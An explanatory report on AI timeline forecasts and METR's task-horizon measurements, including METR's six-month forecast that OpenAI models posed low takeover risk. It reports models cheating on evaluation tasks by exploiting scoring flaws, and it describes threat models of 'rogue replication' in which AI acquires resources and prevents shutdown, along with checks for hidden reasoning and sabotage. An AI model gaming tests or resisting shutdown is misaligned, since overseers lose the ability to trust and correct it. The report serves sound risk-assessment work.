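| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
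| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI vastly better than humans |

The third milestone, which the AI Futures Project also calls AGI (artificial general intelligence), has the longest record. The medians up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so "2028" means mid-2028. The April 2026 figures follow from the project's statement that both medians had moved about a year and a half closer.

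| Issue date | Kokotajlo's median | Change | Lifland's median | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | – | 2031 | – |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 1.5 years later | 2033 | 2 years later |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 0.5 years later | 2035 | 2 years later |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 0.5 years later | January 2035 | 0.5 years earlier |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 1.5 years earlier | Mid-2033 | 1.5 years earlier |

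Over those twelve months Kokotajlo's median moved by about four years in total but ended only one year later than it began. Lifland's moved by six years and ended two years later. Someone who needed to know Kokotajlo's current median to within a year would have had to replace the April 2025 forecast after four months and the January 2026 one after three. Kokotajlo's earlier median of 2027 lasted from December 2022 until January 2025. These periods show how long the forecasters kept a date, but nobody can yet check whether any of the dates was right.

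Forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should already have made it, so revisions in both directions are a better sign than a long series in one direction. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, which suggests that both were slow to react to progress in those years.

The forecast dates for the automated coder have only moved earlier since the project introduced that milestone. The August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

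| Issue date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (about 1.5 years earlier) | Mid-2030 (about 1.5 years earlier) | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (about 7 months earlier) | January 2030 (about 6 months earlier) | January 2029 |

The medians do not show how wide the forecasters' ranges are. In August, Lifland put a 10% chance on the automated coder arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance on it arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on it arriving after April 2030. Their medians are 26 months apart, but they disagree much more about the chance of a long delay.

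Comparing forecasts of different milestones can hide a large revision. In August, Kokotajlo gave the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but in November 2026 Kokotajlo expected it in 2027. A reader who compared the November forecast with Kokotajlo's August median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, could miss this change, because that median was November 2027.

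### The most likely year and the median

The title of AI 2027 refers to a year that was close to the *mode*, or most likely year, in the forecasts of most of its authors. Their medians were later because such forecasts have a long tail of late dates. The invented forecast below has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030.

| Year | Chance of arrival that year | Chance of arrival by the end of the year |
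|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 14% | 39% |
| 2029 | 10% | 49% |
| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | – |

No single year is more likely than 2027, but there is a 75% chance that the AI will not have arrived by the end of that year. A journalist who saw "2027" in one article and "2030" in the next could report a three-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

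In the winter of 2025–26, according to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared the mode of the old forecast with the output of the new model, and some wrote as if the forecasters had been confident of 2027. The articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's settings. In November 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took Kokotajlo's new date of around 2030 to mean that the scenario was finished. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved back by about two years, not three, because his earlier median was 2028.

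The date that the newspapers reported was also the model's result with every setting at its median value, which can be far from the median of the forecast. Suppose a project has two steps, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years. The median for each step is 2 years, which gives a total of 4. But the nine possible totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is 7. One slow step delays the whole project, and a run with every setting at its median leaves out that possibility.

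### Three ways to date the automated coder

The August 2026 version of the project's AI Futures Model estimates when AI will be capable enough to count as an automated coder. It measures progress in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in software. The forecasters extrapolate from three trends to estimate the level of effective compute at which AI will reach this milestone.

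The first is the task time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes with a given success rate. It is hard to know which horizon would amount to an automated coder. In April, Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks after being impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated at the time, that change alone brings the milestone forward by log₂(3) × 4, or about six months.

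The second trend is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue to grow more slowly from now on, by a factor of five to seven a year. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

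They give the most weight to the third trend, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at AI companies. A speed-up of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity they extrapolate is the speed-up minus one:

months to milestone = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up at milestone − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1x, and a speed-up of 20x at the milestone. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The table shows how this date changes when one estimate is replaced with another figure that the forecasters cite.

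| Estimate changed | New value | Months to milestone | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up now | 4x (Anthropic staff survey) | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up now | 1.04x (low end of a METR study) | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months (trend in staff surveys) | 15 | November 2027 |
| Speed-up at milestone | 32x (full model) | 25 | September 2028 |

Using 4x instead of 1.04x shifts the date by 31 months, although both numbers are meant to describe the present. METR thinks its own result is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff surveys probably give results that are too high. The forecasters reply that a constant exaggeration would not affect the growth rate much, but the two surveys used to estimate that rate differ. The September 2025 survey gives the median answer of heavy users of Anthropic's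 coding tool, while the April 2026 survey gives an average.

The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, which the formula leaves out. With Kokotajlo's settings, all three trends led to similar dates, which the AI Futures Project calls a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast is robust. This agreement is weak confirmation, because one person chose the settings for all three and every method relies on the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously drawn to settings that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

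Lifland and Halstead then adjusted the model's results by judgment. Lifland moved the date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and Halstead lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

### Objections to the trend lines

Critics of the original AI 2027 model focused on the shape of its curve. The model gave substantial weight to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling of the task time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months in total, so AI can do tasks of unlimited length after about four years. Critics showed that two such curves could fit the past data closely, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. In that case, the forecaster's choice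 of curve determines the date much more than the data do.

The forecasters accepted some of this criticism. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. The model that replaced it in December 2025 was still sensitive to the assumption of superexponential growth, and switching that assumption off delayed the predicted arrival of an automated coder to 2042. In August 2026 the project listed the dispute over the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of the task time horizon method and gave it as a reason for preferring the speed-up method, where the curve's shape matters less.

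Another objection is that the tests are too tidy. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data on AI's performance on real work at Google and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, and after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, the models managed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from test scores were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, and those in AI 2027 were more than 100 times as long.

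If such a gap stayed the same size, it would only postpone the dates. With a doubling time of four months, a 33-fold gap would delay them by about 20 months and a 100-fold gap by about 27. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because the task length measured inside OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A growing gap would undermine the extrapolated growth rate as well as the starting point.

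AI 2027 expected real work to be harder than the tests, though probably not by so much. Naam's data most weaken the task time horizon method. They weaken the speed-up method less, because a programmer who hands over hundreds of 16-minute tasks may still work much faster. But the automated coder milestone depends on whether AI can replace that programmer, not only speed up the work.

### How one report moved the date in November

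On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. An internal index of the company's model capabilities rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

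Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a speed-up of 1.7x due to AI. The arithmetic is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, since the extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate. In their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three. When they reran the AI 2027 scenario, it reached 1.7x only in about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision. By this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario, although it had seemed to be behind in August.

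The forecasters all now thought that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |
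| Recent improvement in choosing and interpreting experiments, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from the least reliable method. Discarding the simulations that disagree with new evidence makes sense if the model is right and only its settings are uncertain. If the model is wrong, the few simulations that remain may match the evidence by chance, and their later course is a poor guide to the future. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. The dates also moved later when the forecasters added the requirement that simulations match a lower speed-up in May 2026.

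Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic published the index scores but had METR remove most of the material behind its main conclusions, saying it could help competitors. The removed material includes the evidence for METR's judgment that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration. However, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

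Other forecasters reacted less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the superhuman AI researcher a little less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and argues that much of the evidence had been available for months. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an estimate six weeks earlier had already put the acceleration at 1.5x or more. If that is right, the August forecast was out of date well before the project replaced it.

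### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Until August 2026, the project had not decided whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government limits on AI development. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some forecasters assumed otherwise. That month, the project decided that all its forecasts would describe progress "as fast as is technically feasible". The forecasts are therefore conditional on no deliberate slowdown, and anyone using them to predict what will actually happen has to adjust for the chance and effect of one.

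Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down. A reader of the forecast thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown, which would cut the chance of arrival by that date to 10%. The reader's overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. Because this is below 50%, the reader's median arrival date is after the end of 2027, although the forecaster's conditional median is before it.

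The condition stopped being strictly true within months. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called this substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay.

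Rules on how companies use their new models would have more effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days.

| Measure | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

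These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They used the project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

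A shift of two or three days is trivial for a forecast whose methods disagree by more than a year, so Anthropic's announcement is no reason to discard the November dates. A pause across the whole industry would be a reason, because the November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". It doesn't define "substantial", so users must decide when the assumption has failed. The same post calls for an industry-wide pause. If governments and companies agreed to one, the forecast might have helped cause the slowdown that made it inapplicable, and nobody could then score it.

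### Testing a forecast before its date

Forecasters can make an arrival date easier to test by also predicting what should happen before then. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the safety research group Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for publishing a prediction at all but regrets that it did not include intermediate steps. AI 2027 included them, with figures for test scores, revenue, computing power and other quantities.

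In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these figures with events and concluded in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They then adjusted the scenario's dates to match. In the scenario, AI advances from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after the scenario was published. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which moves that advance to between late 2027 and mid-2029, before any allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff.

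Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% figure by averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. By August the project's estimate was 70% to 90%. Coding speed-up lagged far behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. They also recorded clear misses, including the prediction that China would concentrate its AI companies into a single national effort by mid-2026, which they saw no sign of.

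The measured pace of progress is useful for correcting a scenario, but it is not a skill score because the grading has no baseline, such as a continuation of the trends of early 2025. The grading also cannot test calibration, because the scenario gave no probabilities for its intermediate figures. The authors also graded their own work.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, has scored probabilities from a larger group. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI specialists predicted when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030. AI systems did it in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across four AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results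 an average probability of 9.7% and the specialists 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress, but four related questions about a single period of fast progress are not enough to establish whether they generally expect AI too late.

Surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction. The research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later.

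The wording of the question made an even larger difference. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the answer was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. The 2116 date is 69 years later than the 2023 answer for tasks, although the two should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks.

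## METR's six-month forecast of AI risk

In November 2025 the evaluation organisation METR judged that OpenAI's models would pose a very low risk of an AI takeover for the next six months if progress followed its past trend. It based this judgment on a forecast of the longest software tasks the models could complete by April 2026. Unlike the predicted arrival dates for advanced AI, this forecast covered a stated period and had an upper limit that could be checked against later tests. OpenAI's next models stayed within the limit under METR's usual scoring, but shortly before the six months ended, the best AI model's abilities exceeded what METR's tests could measure.

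### How METR measures the task time horizon

METR usually reports the task time horizon for a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Readers can easily mistake it for the time an AI can work unattended, which is how Smith describes it in an AI-generated news report on the OpenAI model GPT-5.4. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time.

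METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the success rate to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A simplified version of the curve is:

chance of success = horizon ÷ (horizon + task length)

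A model with a 2.7-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes people 40 minutes, a 50% chance at 2.7 hours and a 12% chance at 20 hours. These chances are averages over many tasks. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

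The figures apply mainly to self-contained software work that a computer can grade. In a January post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

METR reported in its original paper, from March 2025, that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, increasing it from 170 to 228, and recalculated the doubling times.

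| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The models had not changed, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The top row hardly changed because METR kept its old measurements for the earliest models. The doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks the evaluator includes.

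### From 2 hours 42 minutes to a limit of 20 hours

In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming. It estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This estimate was in line with the trend.

A simple forecast extends that value at a constant doubling time. April was five months away, but METR allowed for two more months of growth, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days before the release. With seven months of growth in total:

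horizon in April = 2.7 hours × 2^(7 ÷ doubling time in months)

A seven-month doubling time gives 5.4 hours and a four-month one gives 9.1 hours.

METR wanted a cautious upper limit instead of a best guess, so it used a more elaborate procedure:

1. It resampled its data many times at random, so that each sample left out some results and counted others more than once. Each sample gave a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models.
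2. In each sample, it moved the starting point back 60 days and extended the horizon forward at that sample's growth rate.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results, the value that only one projection in forty exceeded.

The result was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To reach that, the horizon would have to double every three months from the central estimate, or about every six months from the top of the interval.

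METR then raised the figure to a round 20 hours, because it believed that most other ways of extending the trend would also stay below that. The extra margin was sensible, since at the 89-day doubling time METR published two months later, the same starting value grows to about 14 hours, which is above the supposed worst case. The resampling covered only the uncertainty in the measurements and the growth rate, and assumed that growth would remain exponential. The Bank of England's fan charts have a similar weakness when the economy changes.

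The starting value was also open to dispute. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in how a task was scored, and METR counted those attempts as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and also dropping seven tasks that seemed faulty would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. Even from that higher value, seven months of growth at a four-month doubling time gives 17.7 hours, which is still under 20.

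### How a task length became a statement about risk

METR considered two developments that it regards as likely steps towards an AI takeover. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise causes a very rapid increase in AI capabilities. The other is "rogue replication", in which AI systems obtain the money and computers they need to run independently of people and prevent anyone from shutting them down.

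A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on tasks that take a programmer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game from playing it. METR expected it to fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. METR argued this was too unreliable for a tenfold speed-up. If researchers have to spend 10% of their original working time checking the AI's code, they can be at most ten times as fast, even if the AI writes the code instantly. METR thought detailed checking would take longer than that in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, because police and fraud investigators would be trying to stop the AI.

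METR also expected models to do worse in real settings than in its tests. Models that could solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so artificial, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His criticism weakens any attempt to predict from the trend when that will happen. It weakens an upper limit on what AI can do less, because if the tasks are easier for AI than real work is, the tests overstate its abilities.

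OpenAI's records support METR's expectation. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on OpenAI's internal research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These rates imply a 50% horizon of only a few hours in real research, while the best models at the time managed much longer tasks in METR's tests. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

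METR's forecast was conditional, applying only to models that OpenAI developed in the next six months, and only if there was no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. METR did not say how large an increase would void the forecast, so the date was the only clear expiry condition. METR also left out misuse, biological weapons and sabotage inside AI companies, although it accepted that sabotage could contribute to a takeover even without such a breakthrough or increase in computing power.

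The six-month period was better than the limit METR had set in its earlier forecast for GPT-5. That forecast covered "incremental" development, which METR defined as an improvement no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. Nobody can tell in advance whether the next model will improve by more than that, so users could not know whether the forecast would apply to it. METR acknowledged that the definition was circular and said it would use inputs such as calendar time in future.

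### The assurances from OpenAI

The forecast relied partly on facts that only OpenAI knew. METR sent the company a list of questions on 5 November 2025 and received answers to the most critical ones five days later.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not taught the model to hide information or give misleading results | It had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
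| The model was not suddenly much better at deliberate underperformance or tampering | The measured abilities fitted the growth in effective training compute, and there was no particular reason to expect its reasoning to be harder to monitor |
| METR's results matched OpenAI's evidence | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
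| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work or security | It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and people oversaw any security-critical use |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit were reasonable | It shared confidential information about them |

METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. The confidential information matters most for the forecast, because METR chose the 60-day shift before seeing that information and then used it to justify the 20-hour limit. Readers can repeat the arithmetic but cannot check that justification. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

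Most of the answers described OpenAI's position in November 2025. If the company had started using the model for critical safety work in January, one of the assumptions would have become false four months before the forecast was due to end. METR did not describe any arrangement for OpenAI to report such a change.

### The forecast compared with later models

OpenAI's models are the proper test, because the forecast covered no others. The table shows how their horizons depend on the treatment of cheating.

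| Model | Result published | Cheating counted as failure | Cheating counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours (1.25 to 5.8) | 3.8 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | More than 270 hours |

Smith reported preliminary figures for GPT-5.4. Its horizon was 5.7 hours under METR's usual scoring, well within the limit, and just below 13 hours 25 minutes even with cheating counted as success. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of about 6 hours, judging by a comparison in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). That was less than half the limit but well above the trend, which implied only about 3 hours one month after the November test. By April the trend implied 4.4 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 6.4 with a four-month one, which is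 close to GPT-5.4's 5.7 hours.

This check is incomplete. In May 2026 METR listed GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, as unmeasured. The forecast also covered unreleased models, which outsiders could not test at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol may be the best available evidence about those models. METR published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June, so if OpenAI had a similar model 60 days earlier, that would have been in late April.

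GPT-5.6 Sol's central estimate of 11.3 hours is below the limit, but the interval around that estimate extends well above the limit. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not make fully automated AI research possible.

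The tasks used for measurement also changed between the forecast and the check. The January revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Depending on which adjustment applies, the original limit of 13 hours 25 minutes corresponds to 15 to 21 hours on the revised tasks, which makes it easier for the forecast to pass.

Anthropic's models progressed faster on the same measure.

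| Model | Horizon on the revised tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (measured by May 2026) | At least 16 hours | No precise estimate |

Claude Mythos Preview passed the 13 hours 25 minutes projected for OpenAI, though nobody can tell whether it passed 20 hours. Naam gives the model's horizon at an 80% success rate as 4 hours. These results do not count against a forecast about OpenAI, but a government that wanted to know what any company's AI might be able to do by May 2026 would have found METR's limit too low, or at best untested. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from far below the limit to far above it, so it is unclear whether the limit was too low or too high for that model.

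The judgment about risk is harder to test than the task lengths. No AI takeover occurred, but there probably wouldn't have been one even if the risk had been several times higher than METR thought. The tenfold speed-up is easier to check. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news report in Spanish. That is well short of ten, though METR compared Anthropic with its own earlier pace, not with researchers who had no AI. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

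### Why measurements stop at 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." According to the technology news site The Decoder, this is because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot. The simplified curve shows what happens when METR has no tasks too hard for the model.

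| Task length | Success rate with a 16-hour horizon | Success rate with a 32-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 89% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 67% |

On five 16-hour tasks, the weaker model would succeed on 2.5 on average, and the stronger one, with twice the horizon, on 3.3. Shorter tasks add some information, but the two models' success rates on them are much closer together. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the revised set that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

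The problem had been growing for months. According to Lee, METR struggled to put an upper bound on Claude Opus 4.6's ability because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's estimate for it was about twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the interval was too wide to show whether progress had sped up. In a March post, METR (2026) explained that a shortage of hard tasks makes results more sensitive to how analysts process the data. Correcting one modelling mistake had just lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

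Counting cheating as success caused even larger differences. It multiplied the horizon by 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and by more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software.

METR published the notice eleven days before the six months ended. The forecast's 20-hour limit was above 16 hours, so the tests could not reliably distinguish a model that had exceeded the limit from one that had not. The tests had this weakness from the start. In November 2025, METR had combined the best result any model had achieved on each task, and even this composite had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

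The notice also prevented METR from renewing the forecast in the same way, because a new six-month forecast needs a reliable starting value. The trend may have been as regular as before, but METR could no longer measure where the models were on it. Starting from 16 hours, with a four-month doubling time, six months of growth plus the 60-day shift would give a horizon of 64 hours, far longer than the tasks could confirm.

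### Newer measures and a statement about the next 12 months

METR has since tried a measure with no fixed ceiling. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper for improvements that need less than this budget, and people are cheaper for larger ones. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to make the training 1% faster. Six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%.

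METR also extended the original measure with a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 15 times the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that growth continued after the older tests could no longer measure it.

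Part of the update covers tasks that a computer cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Forecasting risk requires these trends because automating AI research includes choosing what to research and judging the results.

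In its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, METR also announced that it would look beyond single models and assess the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry. This would avoid the gap that Claude Mythos Preview exposed.

METR's most recent forecast is in its November 2026 report on Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. The period is twice as long as in the 2025 forecast, but the claim is much weaker because METR expects that progress can continue without giving an upper limit on how far it might go.

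## Rules on when an AI risk assessment expires

METR gave its November 2025 judgment about OpenAI an end date, but a risk assessment without an end date is also a forecast. When a company tests a model and calls the risk acceptable, it expects the risk to stay acceptable while people use the model. During that time, the company may train the model further, customers may connect it to new tools, and outsiders may find ways around its safeguards. Even without further training, a model that could not break into a company's network in January may be able to in June because it can now run the code it writes.

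Under both the European Union's Code of Practice and the AI company Anthropic's policy, an AI risk assessment can stand for at most about six months, and certain events require an earlier update. Most of these events trigger an update only once the company notices them, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one incident.

Companies sometimes state which future models a risk assessment covers. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. Such a scope works as an expiry condition because the first model outside it needs a new assessment.

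### What the EU Code asks companies to predict

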